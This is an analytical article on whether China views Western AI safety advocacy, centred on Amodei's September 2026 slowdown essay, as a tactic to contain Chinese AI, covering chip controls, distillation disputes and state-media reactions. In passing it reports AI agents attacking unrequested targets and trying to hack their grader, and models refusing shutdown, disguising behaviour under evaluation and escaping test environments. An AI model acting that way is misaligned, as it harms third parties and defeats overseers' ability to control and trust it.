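# Is AI safety advocacy seen in China as a Western attempt to contain Chinese AI?

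## What is the claim that AI safety is a Western containment tactic?

Many AI researchers and some AI companies and campaign groups argue that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm and needs limits, testing or slower development. Some Chinese officials, state newspapers and scholars respond that this advocacy, at least when it comes from the West, serves to hold back Chinese AI. This belief, the containment view, has milder and harsher versions.

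On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. The next day the Global Times, a Chinese state tabloid, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and, in the English wording of The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI as ‘Cold War’* (2026), said its true agenda was "to curb China's AI development". The Chinese text, reposted by Beijing Daily as *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), objects to Amodei's proposed response to AI risk, but accepts that fast progress in AI has brought safety risks and a danger of losing control of the technology, and that all of humanity shares the problem. The English report omits this concession.

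*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators employee-like access, that companies in democratic countries agree to limit the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. According to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), Amodei also asked Washington to bar sales of powerful chips and chipmaking machinery to China, pursue smugglers and curb the remote use of data centres abroad. The Global Times read this as a plan to choke China first to widen the gap, then negotiate a joint slowdown while ahead. Amodei wrote that his steps need not come strictly in order.

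### The technical terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A developer trains such a model by adjusting its parameters, or weights, through calculations that run for weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. A company short of chips has to train smaller models or wait longer, and it can run fewer experiments and serve fewer users.

This is why export controls, the US rules that limit China's access to advanced AI chips, matter so much here. They restrict sales of the chips and of chipmaking equipment, as well as remote access to the chips. The rules cover equipment because a country that can make its own chips does not need to buy them. Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic, told the US Senate that access to chips and the tools to make them was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. However, ChinAI's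 *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* points to the risk that controls push China to build its own high-end chip industry sooner, which matters more if AI takes a decade or longer to have a major impact.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It lets the weaker model's developer benefit from computation that someone else has paid for. American officials have accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba of copying US technology this way, and Beijing replies that the practice is common in the industry, according to ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026). Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) also treats it as a widely accepted technique.

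An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Chinese developers increasingly release their models this way, while Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models private. This matters for safety rules because a developer cannot recall a model once people have copied it. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, criticizes open models because users can strip out their safeguards, and closed models because outsiders can hardly audit theirs.

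Loss of control, one of the dangers in dispute, is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Amodei's main example is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Recursive self-improvement, another disputed danger, means AI systems building better AI systems with little human involvement. Amodei thinks it has begun, and fears that it could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the results. He responds with a slowdown proposal, a term that covers any plan to slow the advance of frontier capabilities, whether one party slows or several do.

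### Weak, middle and strong versions

In the weak version of the containment claim, AI's risks are real, but Americans also use safety arguments to justify restrictions on China. A July 2026 Global Times column, *GT Voice: Who is bringing geopolitics into global discourse on AI?*, objects to such use of safety arguments. It criticizes chip controls, a possible US ban on Chinese models and a bill requiring a "kill switch" in powerful AI systems, all of which it describes as "ostensibly justified under the banner of national security or AI safety". The bill is an odd example of a restriction on China, since it would bind American developers.

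The weak version needs only cases in which officials or companies give safety as a reason for restricting China, and Amodei has provided one. His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), restated his third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". The weak version would be hard to defend if the restrictions turned out to rest on military and trade arguments alone, with safety advocates absent or opposed.

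The middle version is that the main purpose of slowdown proposals is to preserve the American lead, whether or not the risks are real. Statements of intent support this version, as do terms that bind China but not American firms. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes the most useful statement for this case, Amodei's prediction that his measures on China would "widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years.

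Proposals that would constrain American companies regardless of what China does count against the containment claim. Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators is a modest example, because the company made it without waiting for anyone else. Reciprocal terms also count against the claim, but less than they seem to. An analysis from Fudan University describes one proposed pause as conditional on laboratories in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together under effective verification. Stopping at the same time would keep whoever is ahead in the lead, so a suspicious reader in Beijing could still see these apparently even-handed terms as containment.

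Amodei wants democracies to have a lead so that they can slow down without China overtaking them. His Chinese critics think the talk of slowing down is meant to protect that lead. The same text supports either reading. Better evidence would be whether advocates keep asking for a slowdown when it threatens the American position, and whether they asked for one before Chinese models became competitive.

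In the strong version of the claim, advocates have exaggerated or invented the catastrophic risks for strategic or commercial ends. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes Li Yong, a trade researcher who comes close to this view. He dismisses the tech giants' talk of runaway AI as a packaged narrative that protects the interests of capital. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, told the Global Times that AI companies have strong short-term incentives to present their technology as more dangerous than it is, but he also said that people should take the long-term risks seriously.

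An incentive to exaggerate does not prove that anyone exaggerated. Better evidence for the strong version of the claim would be internal records in which company leaders disown their public warnings, or reported incidents that prove false or overstated when examined. The best evidence against it comes from people who gain nothing from an American lead and report the same dangers. TC260's drafters describe models that refused an instruction to shut down, disguised their behaviour under evaluation, or broke out of test environments into real external systems. Their account is hard to reconcile with the idea that Americans invented the danger. It is weaker evidence against exaggeration, because the drafters attribute these cases to industry reports and not to their own tests.

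A Chinese official who accepts the weak or middle version of the claim can still want an agreement on loss of control, because he thinks the danger is or may be real. An official who believes that advocates invented the danger doesn't have that reason to negotiate.

### Rejecting a slowdown, doubting motives, denying the risk

Quite a few people hold one of these positions without the other two. Donald Trump rejects a slowdown and denies the risk, calling the whole concern a "hoax", according to Global Times' *Why rivals Altman, Musk and Amodei made a rare joint call* (2026). Amodei affirms the risk and wants a slower pace, but he calls an outright pause infeasible and undesirable, and he thinks the pause that campaigners demanded in 2023 made little sense at the time. The ChinAI newsletter treats Anthropic's sense of emergency as a rhetorical strategy, so this kind of suspicion is not limited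 to Chinese state media.

The Chinese state press mostly doubts the motives behind Western AI safety advocacy. On 14 September, the state-owned China Daily accused Amodei and two other American executives of a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* pointed out that China released TC260's new framework, with its own warning about recursive self-improvement, on the same day. Two days later, China Daily published an item headlined *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (China Daily, 2026).

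The Chinese government accepts that losing control of AI is a real risk, but it does not want to slow down. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* describes regulators who plan for loss of control while the government pushes AI into every industry. So a Chinese commentator's complaint that America wants to slow China down is evidence of what he thinks about American motives, but not of whether he fears the technology.

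### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. Depending on context, it can refer to extreme risks from AI, the cybersecurity of models or the control of politically sensitive content, according to *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024).

The official English version of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) translates *anquan* as both "safety" and "security". The word is "Safety" in the title, part of "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name, and "security" in the first principle, which calls for "equal emphasis on development and security" (发展和安全并重). An American safety researcher could sincerely endorse that principle, taking it to mean that testing and safeguards should keep up with capabilities. A Chinese official could endorse it just as sincerely, with political stability, network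 defence and chip supply in mind as well as loss of control.

The risks that TC260 lists fit the official's broad reading. In the 2024 text, one entry covers AI that tries to seize control from humans, and another covers countries that use "technology barriers and export restrictions" to disrupt the supply of chips and software. The 2026 edition keeps the supply-chain entry and explicitly names export controls. By this usage, American chip controls are themselves an AI safety risk. A Chinese reader who accepts a plan that pairs slower development with tighter controls must therefore accept more of one *anquan* risk to reduce another. Chinese policy advisers also like to invoke an old Party saying, which Sheehan translates as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security," and which implies that slowing down is itself dangerous.

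Analysts disagree about how far the shared wording hides a real difference. China Media Project, a research group, is sceptical of the pledge on "AI safety and security" that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. Ten of those companies contributed to national standards that list 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top, and that require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Sheehan finds a different meaning in a 2024 decision of the Party leadership, which places its call for AI safety oversight alongside disaster relief, drug safety and biosecurity, and discusses generative AI content in a separate section. Each reading fits its own text, so the meaning of *anquan* in a given document is best judged from the topics that appear around it.

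### How much weight a Chinese source carries

Foreign reports often attribute to "China" or "Beijing" anything that appears in a Chinese newspaper. The sources differ a great deal in authority:

| Source | Who speaks | What it tells a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's speech or Party decision | The top leadership | Sets the direction for every ministry, usually in general terms |
| Ministry statement | One government department | Gives the official position; binds companies only if the ministry issues it as a rule |
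| People's Daily commentary | The newspaper of the Party's Central Committee | Signals how the leadership wants officials to understand policy |
| Global Times editorial | A tabloid under the People's Daily | Shows which arguments the Party is content to see in print; commits nobody |
| China Daily editorial | A state-owned English-language newspaper | Shows what the state wants foreigners to hear; weak evidence of domestic opinion |
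| Quoted expert | An individual whom a reporter picked | Gives one opinion, after an editor's selection |
| Social media post | Anyone | Shows the author's view, and that censors have so far left it up |

Xi Jinping's backing can give a phrase an official standing that newspaper editorials cannot. In 2021 an expert committee of the science ministry called for AI to stay "always under human control". Sheehan describes that document as soft law from a single ministry, which did not necessarily reflect the leadership's views. In October 2023 Xi introduced a governance initiative with nearly the same words, which made them a principle backed by the top leadership.

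By law, a Chinese company must file its model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before a public launch, and the model must meet the regulator's standards. TC260 drafted its framework under the same regulator's guidance, but the framework only makes recommendations, so it is good evidence of what officials worry about but weaker evidence of what they will enforce.

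Quoted experts vary the most in influence. Sheehan notes that senior academics in China often have more say in policy than their American counterparts because they sit on the bodies that advise the government. Gao Wen, a computer scientist who has written about catastrophic risk from AI, has led a study session for the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body. His remarks carry far more weight than those of the telecom commentators the Global Times tends to quote.

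Republication can also make a source seem more authoritative than it is. On 14 September 2026, the article *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (People's Daily Online, 2026) appeared on the website of the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper. The credit line reads "Global Times", which is a tabloid, so citing the news story as the voice of the People's Daily overstates its authority.

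## How did the suspicion arise before September 2026?

Before AI safety came into the dispute, Chinese officials were already accusing the United States of using security as an excuse to hold back Chinese technology. They made the accusation about computer chips in October 2022, and over the next four years they repeated it, often in the same words, about one company's ban on Chinese customers and about distillation. By August 2026, state media were making it about AI safety rules too. Yet in 2023, a Chinese state newspaper supported Western campaigners who called for a pause in AI development.

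### The chip controls of October 2022

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, announced a new aim for American export controls. He said the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, but he now wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced chips (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He added that the sanctions on Russia had shown how export controls could wear down an adversary's military over time.

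The Commerce Department issued the new rules three weeks later, on 7 October. They restricted sales to China of the most powerful computing chips, parts for supercomputers and chipmaking machinery. Exporters could expect to be refused a licence to supply any Chinese-owned factory that made logic chips of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or newer, and Americans needed a licence even to help such a factory with its work. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export control office, said in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) that China used these products to build advanced weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. One official also mentioned China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The release did not mention accidents or loss of control. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *US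 Government Expands Export Controls* (2022) reports that at a briefing on 13 October the bureau itself connected the rules with Sullivan's phrase about the largest possible lead.

China's foreign ministry replied within a day. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said the United States was abusing export controls to "maintain its sci-tech hegemony" (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on October 8, 2022*, 2022). Six days later, she objected to the "overstretching of the national security concept" (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on October 14, 2022*, 2022). Officials and experts who spoke to China Daily (2022) described a systematic push to "contain China's rise in technology".

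These critics had a good case on chips. Sullivan had said publicly that he wanted the largest possible lead, and the rules affected commercial companies as well as the army. The military reasons may also have been sincere, since the same chips can run a chatbot or a weapons simulation. But this was not yet any version of the containment view, because the Americans had not argued from AI safety and Mao was complaining about national security in the ordinary military sense.

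The controls also frightened people in China. Singer and Sheehan (2025) write in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that in late 2022 the controls looked like a major, perhaps existential, threat to Chinese AI. Their effect later turned out to be modest, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia, the American chip designer, created new ones that complied with the rules. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which showed how far Chinese developers had fallen behind. China's economy was also weak, growing by only 3.1 percent that year.

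The government responded by regulating its own AI companies less strictly. In April 2023 the internet regulator published draft rules that would have required developers to guarantee that all their training data and outputs were true and accurate. Scholars objected in public, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and in July the regulator issued a softer version. The government was anxious to catch up, so it had reasons to dislike a slowdown regardless of what it thought of American motives.

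### The pause letter of March 2023

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They did not single out any country or ask for trade restrictions, so the Chinese reaction is a fair test of whether people there distrusted safety advocacy itself.

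Some of the state press was friendly. On 3 April, China Daily's editorial *Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity* (2023) called for a "suspension button" for giant AI systems as the only way to stop them from becoming uncontrollable. The same newspaper would later attack the September 2026 call for a slowdown. Ten days after the editorial, Science and Technology Daily, another state newspaper, ran Gong's (2023) opinion article on the letter, *Out-of-control AI Race Could Threaten Humanity*.

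Several Chinese scientists and entrepreneurs signed the letter. The best known was Zeng Yi, who directs an AI ethics centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and sat on a UNESCO expert group. He told Shen (2023), a reporter for the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao, that companies were all rushing into large models but few discussed how to prevent the risks. He thought a six-month pause was necessary but too short, and he considered the threat from AI comparable to climate change, and perhaps more urgent. In the South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*, one signatory hoped for a better way to coordinate development across big companies, though he did not agree with everything in the letter. Alfonso Ngan, an engineering dean at the University of Hong Kong, was concerned about his own university, which needed a semester to decide how students could use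 such tools.

The most prominent objector was Zhou Hongyi, founder of the cybersecurity company 360 Security Technology. In the Global Times' *AI development ‘should not stop’, as new industrial revolution could emerge* (2023), he said that Chinese companies needed about two years to match GPT-4, that it was too early to worry about the risks, and that the greatest risk to security was a lack of development. Jin Xianmin, a quantum researcher in Shanghai, told the newspaper that nobody should call a halt to technological progress. Zhou did think the technology could be dangerous, though. *Qihoo 360 founder says call by tech experts for pause in AI* (Jiang) reported his prediction that some version between GPT-6 and GPT-8 would become conscious and might even evolve into a new species.

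Neither Zhou nor Jin accused the signatories of plotting against China. Such an accusation would have been odd, because no Chinese company had a model as good as GPT-4, so the pause would have stopped the American leaders while their Chinese competitors caught up. Zhou said that a moratorium would not hinder China. In the spring of 2023 it was Americans who worried that China would gain from a pause, as Fung and Commander (2023) reported in *America Pausing AI Sparks Concerns About China Making Gains*. China Daily carried Zhou's objections in Liu (2023), *360 Security Group founders says it's too early to worry*, four days before it came out in favour of a pause, which suggests that the Party had not given editors a line to follow.

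Two Beijing research centres, CLAI and CAIEG, also surveyed opinion on the letter. *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023) reports the 566 responses their online questionnaire had received by 4 April. About 33 percent of respondents wanted a pause, including some who wanted it to cover all large models, while 31 percent opposed one and 30 percent thought it would have no effect. But 91 percent wanted a compulsory ethics and safety framework for every large model used in social services, as did 81 percent of the researchers who worked on large models.

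Opponents and doubters of the call for a pause mostly argued that large models did more good than harm, that development and regulation should go together, that nobody could stop the work, or that the models were overrated. The comment closest to suspicion was that the call was "just a show".

The survey has limits. Zeng, one of the researchers who ran the survey, had signed the letter, and 85 percent of respondents had already used products built on large models. The researchers also summarized the written answers, so a few that expressed suspicion could have been lost. Still, if many respondents had thought the letter was an American trick, the summary would probably show some sign of it.

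### The Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023

On 17 October 2023, the United States tightened its chip controls and added more Chinese companies to its trade blacklist. China's commerce ministry again complained that the United States was "overstretching the concept of national security", according to Business Today's *China accuses US of abusing export control on semiconductors* (2023). That week, Xi Jinping presented China's proposal for governing AI worldwide.

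The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) states that all countries, whatever their size or social system, should have equal rights to develop and use AI. China therefore opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". It also opposes disrupting the AI supply chain "through technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures".

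The ministry names no country, but its targets are easy to recognize. "Unilateral coercive measures" is a standard diplomatic term for sanctions and trade restrictions imposed without United Nations approval, and Beijing counts American chip controls among them. "Exclusive groups" fits the alliances that Sullivan had praised a year earlier, when he spoke of turning the G7 into a "steering committee of the free world". "Ideological lines" fits any plan that divides countries into democracies and autocracies. Beijing could therefore object to Amodei's later plan for democracies to agree first, even if it fully believed his warnings about the danger.

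In the next paragraph, the government asks for a testing system based on risk levels, and for developers to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It also supports discussions at the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI. So in October 2023 China officially accepted the danger and rejected the restrictions, but didn't claim that anyone was using the danger to justify the restrictions. Its position therefore fell short of even the weak version of the containment view. Two weeks later China took part in Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and in May 2024 its diplomats discussed AI risks with American officials in Geneva.

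### DeepSeek and Chinese confidence

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that Singer and Sheehan place at the global frontier. Its success seemed to surprise China's leaders, who invited leading AI developers to high-level Party meetings and encouraged local governments to adopt AI in critical infrastructure faster. Singer and Sheehan argue that the leadership prioritizes growth when it feels technologically weak and reasserts control when it feels strong. By that pattern, DeepSeek's success should have made Beijing more willing to regulate AI, but the weak economy gave it a reason to keep prioritizing growth.

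DeepSeek also changed what a slowdown would mean for China. In 2023, a pause at the level of GPT-4 would not have held Chinese companies back. By 2025, a pause at the frontier could stop them too, and American companies had a competitor worth stopping. The middle version of the containment view, that slowdown proposals mainly protect the American lead, is much more plausible when Chinese companies are close behind.

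The same release helped to link safety advocacy with trade restrictions through Amodei, who was already among the best-known people warning of catastrophe from AI. He publicly advocated technological sanctions on China, particularly after DeepSeek's success, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025). In April 2025 Anthropic accused China of smuggling chips. Nvidia, which profits from selling chips, told American companies to innovate and stop telling "tall tales". Chinese state media were still quoting the rebuke five months later.

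### Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled customers

Anthropic had never offered its services in China, but Chinese companies were using them through subsidiaries abroad. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (4 September 2025) barred any organization more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported countries such as China, wherever the organization operated. A lawyer told AFP that this was the first formal public ban of its kind by a major American AI company, but expected little immediate commercial effect because the affected Chinese groups were already choosing domestic tools.

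Anthropic justified the ban by arguing that Chinese law can compel companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, and that such customers could build military applications or use distillation to compete with American companies. It restated its support for strong export controls. It also said that the "safety and security" of AI development depends on keeping the technology from authoritarian adversaries, and that AI companies should make sure it serves "US and allied strategic interests". A Chinese reader who suspected that American companies treat safety and American advantage as one cause would find clear evidence here. Anthropic would answer that an authoritarian military with frontier AI is itself a safety problem. That position is coherent, but the risk it describes is misuse by China, and China cannot be a partner against that risk as it could be against loss of control.

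Beijing's official reply to Anthropic's restrictions was mild. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said he did not know the details but that China opposed "politicizing trade and sci-tech issues" and using them as a weapon (CGTN, *U.S. AI startup Anthropic expands restrictions on Chinese entities*, 2025). Liang and Hu (2025) were harsher in *Anthropic's Ban Fails to Curb China's Booming AI Industry*, published in Science and Technology Daily. They saw the ban as part of an escalating American "technological suppression" of China, though they left open whether politicians or the company had prompted it. They also thought it would fail because China had DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models. Part of their evidence was a Reddit thread in which most commenters called the ban good news for Chinese AI.

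All three writers and officials were discussing a trade restriction. Liang and Hu rejected the claim that Chinese companies serve the military and intelligence services, and they ignored Anthropic's wider warnings about AI. If safety arguments had annoyed them, Anthropic would have been the obvious company to attack for making them.

### The distillation dispute of 2026

The next quarrel began in February 2026, when OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, according to The Next Web. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic agreed that distillation is a widely used and legitimate method, which AI companies use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their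 own models. It objected to the false accounts and to access from places where it does not sell.

Washington took up the issue in April. On 22 April a House committee advanced a bill to identify, publicly list and authorize sanctions against the organizations behind such copying, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The next day Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by mostly Chinese groups, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026) reports that the administration promised to work with American AI companies to detect the copying.

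Along with the accusation of theft, the White House warned that distillation could weaken a model's safety features, according to New Kerala's *US Flags Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms* (2026). The concern is technically reasonable, since a developer can train on another model's useful answers without copying its refusals. But it came from the administration of a president who would later call worries about runaway AI a "hoax". This is good evidence for the weak version, because officials who showed little interest in AI safety elsewhere raised it when it supported a measure against China. Analysts at Fudan University read the memo as a new round of technology controls "in the name of distillation".

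On 16 July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which it described as world-class on several tests, and American officials threatened to investigate and punish Chinese companies for distillation. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), on 27 July, was the Chinese government's first direct reply on K3. The spokesperson said that the Americans had no evidence and no legal basis, and called the threats a "double standard" and "hegemonic behavior". The ministry added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and that nearly 200 American startups had urged Washington not to cut off access to these models.

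The ministry was right that distillation goes on in both countries, but it did not address the false accounts in Anthropic's complaint. American companies can learn from many Chinese models without such accounts because the models are open-weight. The ministry also defended distillation as normal while denying that Chinese companies had relied on it, as the American translators of its statement pointed out. Its demand for evidence is stronger for K3, because Anthropic's figures were five months older than that model. Outsiders also cannot check those figures against Anthropic's records. The ministry also argued that Chinese models had followed American ones too quickly to be copies. That could rule out copying from the newest American release, but not from earlier ones.

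By September the Chinese commerce ministry had also accused Washington of trying to preserve a monopoly in computing power and data. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), which reported the accusation, the ministry's spokesperson called distillation a "neutral technical means". The grievance is coherent, because restricting both chips and distillation closes two ways of catching up. This explains why Chinese officials connect the measures, though it does not excuse fraud. In the same statement, the ministry threatened countermeasures and said that both countries should handle AI's risks responsibly and that China was willing to discuss them.

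### From trade restrictions to safety rules

On 30 August 2026, ten days before that statement, Yuyuantantian, a social media account that belongs to the state broadcaster CCTV and often signals official thinking, went further in a post titled "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease". According to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), the post said that Washington was trying to turn the "safety boundaries" it had drawn into default rules for the world, and that American talk of "control" was meant to make China accept an order partly defined by American companies.

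Here the safety rules themselves had become suspect. The authors still held only the weak version of the containment view. They asked both sides to separate "genuine security threats" from "mere technological competition", which implies that some threats are genuine. They also demanded that Washington prove that American companies follow the same safety, disclosure and audit rules, a reasonable condition that many Western safety advocates would support.

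Fear was also behind the suspicion. People familiar with Chinese officials' thinking told Bloomberg that the officials worried that Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model with restricted access, could be used as a weapon against China, and asked why Anthropic would not let China use it for normal purposes. A restriction that an American developer may see as caution can look to Beijing like a rival keeping a weapon to itself.

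### Did suspicion follow the restrictions or the safety arguments?

The episodes differ in whether Americans were restricting China, arguing from AI safety, or doing both:

| Date | Episode | Restriction on China | AI safety argument | Chinese charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Chip controls | Yes | No | Security is an excuse for hegemony |
| March 2023 | Pause letter | No | Yes | None of containment in the press reports or survey above |
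| September 2025 | Anthropic's ban | Yes | Yes, about misuse by China | Suppression of Chinese technology |
| April to September 2026 | Distillation measures | Yes | Yes, as a side argument | Double standard and monopoly |
| August 2026 | Rules for AI talks | Yes, in the background | Yes | Safety rules serve American control |

Restrictions provoked the charge in 2022 without any involvement from safety advocates, while a prominent safety argument with no restriction attached did not provoke it in 2023. The officials' wording also suggests that they were reacting to restrictions. Mao in 2022, Guo in 2025 and the commerce ministry in July 2026 all accused the Americans of "politicizing" technology and using it as a tool, although they were talking about chips, a company's terms of service and distillation, respectively. Their repeated use of this language is evidence of how they view American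 restrictions, but weak evidence of how they view AI risk.

But Chinese models also became competitive between 2023 and 2026, which weakens the comparison. The pause letter may have been received warmly because a pause would not have hurt China at the time and might have helped it. One way to distinguish the two explanations is to see how Chinese officials react to someone who asks for a slowdown now and opposes chip controls. If the restrictions cause the suspicion, officials should give that person a hearing, but if China's stake in the race causes it, they would distrust that person too. None of the episodes before September 2026 provides this test, and neither does Amodei's essay, because he asked for both a slower pace and tighter chip controls.

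## What did Chinese officials and state media say about the September 2026 calls for a slowdown?

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on a Saturday. Two Chinese state newspapers and the foreign ministry had responded by Monday, and the Global Times returned to the subject on Wednesday and Friday.

### What Amodei proposed

Amodei wanted AI development to slow down for two reasons. He thought recursive self-improvement had sped it up since about the summer of 2026, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The agents had sacrificed themselves for the group's success and had tried to hack the system that graded their work. He thought that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He argued that an extra year or two of research on today's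 models could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, not to stop training models, and he wanted outsiders to confirm that they had done so. Under the first step of his plan, evaluators from groups such as METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, would work inside each company, much as government supervisors work inside some banks. They would examine the training process as well as the finished model. The later steps depend on these evaluators, because a company that slows down needs to know that its competitors have slowed down too. Amodei expected parts of the second step, an agreement among companies in democratic countries, to be legally difficult without government support. He proposed the third step, coordination with authoritarian governments, only "to the extent this is possible".

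Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was that China might refuse to slow down, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). His essay answered that any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" that American companies hold, because if they slowed by more than that, Chinese projects would pull ahead. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes and criticizes the essay.

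*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei agreeing with Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger". Amodei wrote that Chinese developers would run alignment risks (the danger that a system pursues aims its developers did not intend) that American companies were "carefully preventing". Even if nothing went wrong, he argued, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

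So he asked for restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against unauthorized distillation, and better security against the theft of model weights, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* also reports.

Under Amodei's rule about the lead, if American companies were nine months ahead, they could delay by up to nine months before Chinese companies drew level. If chip controls stretched the lead to fifteen months, they could delay for six months longer. On this reasoning, the lead gives American companies time for safety, and export controls give them more. Using all of that time would let China draw level, which would be hard to reconcile with an aim of containing it. But Amodei also wrote that pacing would not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI", so he does not seem to have meant to use it all.

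According to Shultz, the only agreement with Beijing he was willing to call likely in the CBS interview was a treaty against using AI to make biological weapons. Falcucci notes in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* that the essay also mentions a larger precedent, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap some of their nuclear weapons.

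### Who endorsed it

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and said his company would also admit independent evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold new capabilities back from the public. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, also counts Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the supporters.

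In the replies these outlets quote, Altman and Musk backed pacing and did not mention chips or China. But President Trump rejected a slowdown on 14 September because he wanted to keep the American lead, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

### The Global Times commentary

The Global Times replied first, in a short Chinese commentary on 13 September. It said the essay looked like a voice of reason but hid many clauses meant to contain China, according to *《环球时报》指Anthropic吁放缓AI发展是“冷战剧本”*, a summary in Zaobao, Singapore's main Chinese-language newspaper. ABC Color lists the three clauses the Global Times had in mind, which are the three protections Amodei requested.

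The complaint about model weights is the weakest of these. A company that guards its own weights doesn't deprive Chinese competitors of anything they were entitled to, and it also keeps the weights away from criminals. Chip controls are a better example, because they stop Chinese companies from buying chips that the sellers would gladly sell them.

The commentary attributed three aims to Amodei's plan: to hold back Chinese AI, to protect Washington's monopoly at the frontier, and to shut China out of the global governance of AI. It compared the plan with Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI and chip supply chains that excludes China. The third charge is hard to reconcile with the essay, in which Amodei asks governments to seek an agreement with Beijing. He does propose that democracies settle their own rules first. China could reasonably object to joining a negotiation with much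 already decided, but that is a lesser grievance than being excluded.

The newspaper also argued on practical grounds that trying to contain China while talking about global safety is a delusion, because China is too large and too open a supplier of AI to leave out. It said cutting China off would raise the cost of trial and error and the risk of losing control of AI. This argument works only if loss of control is a real danger, so it is inconsistent with the strong version of the containment view.

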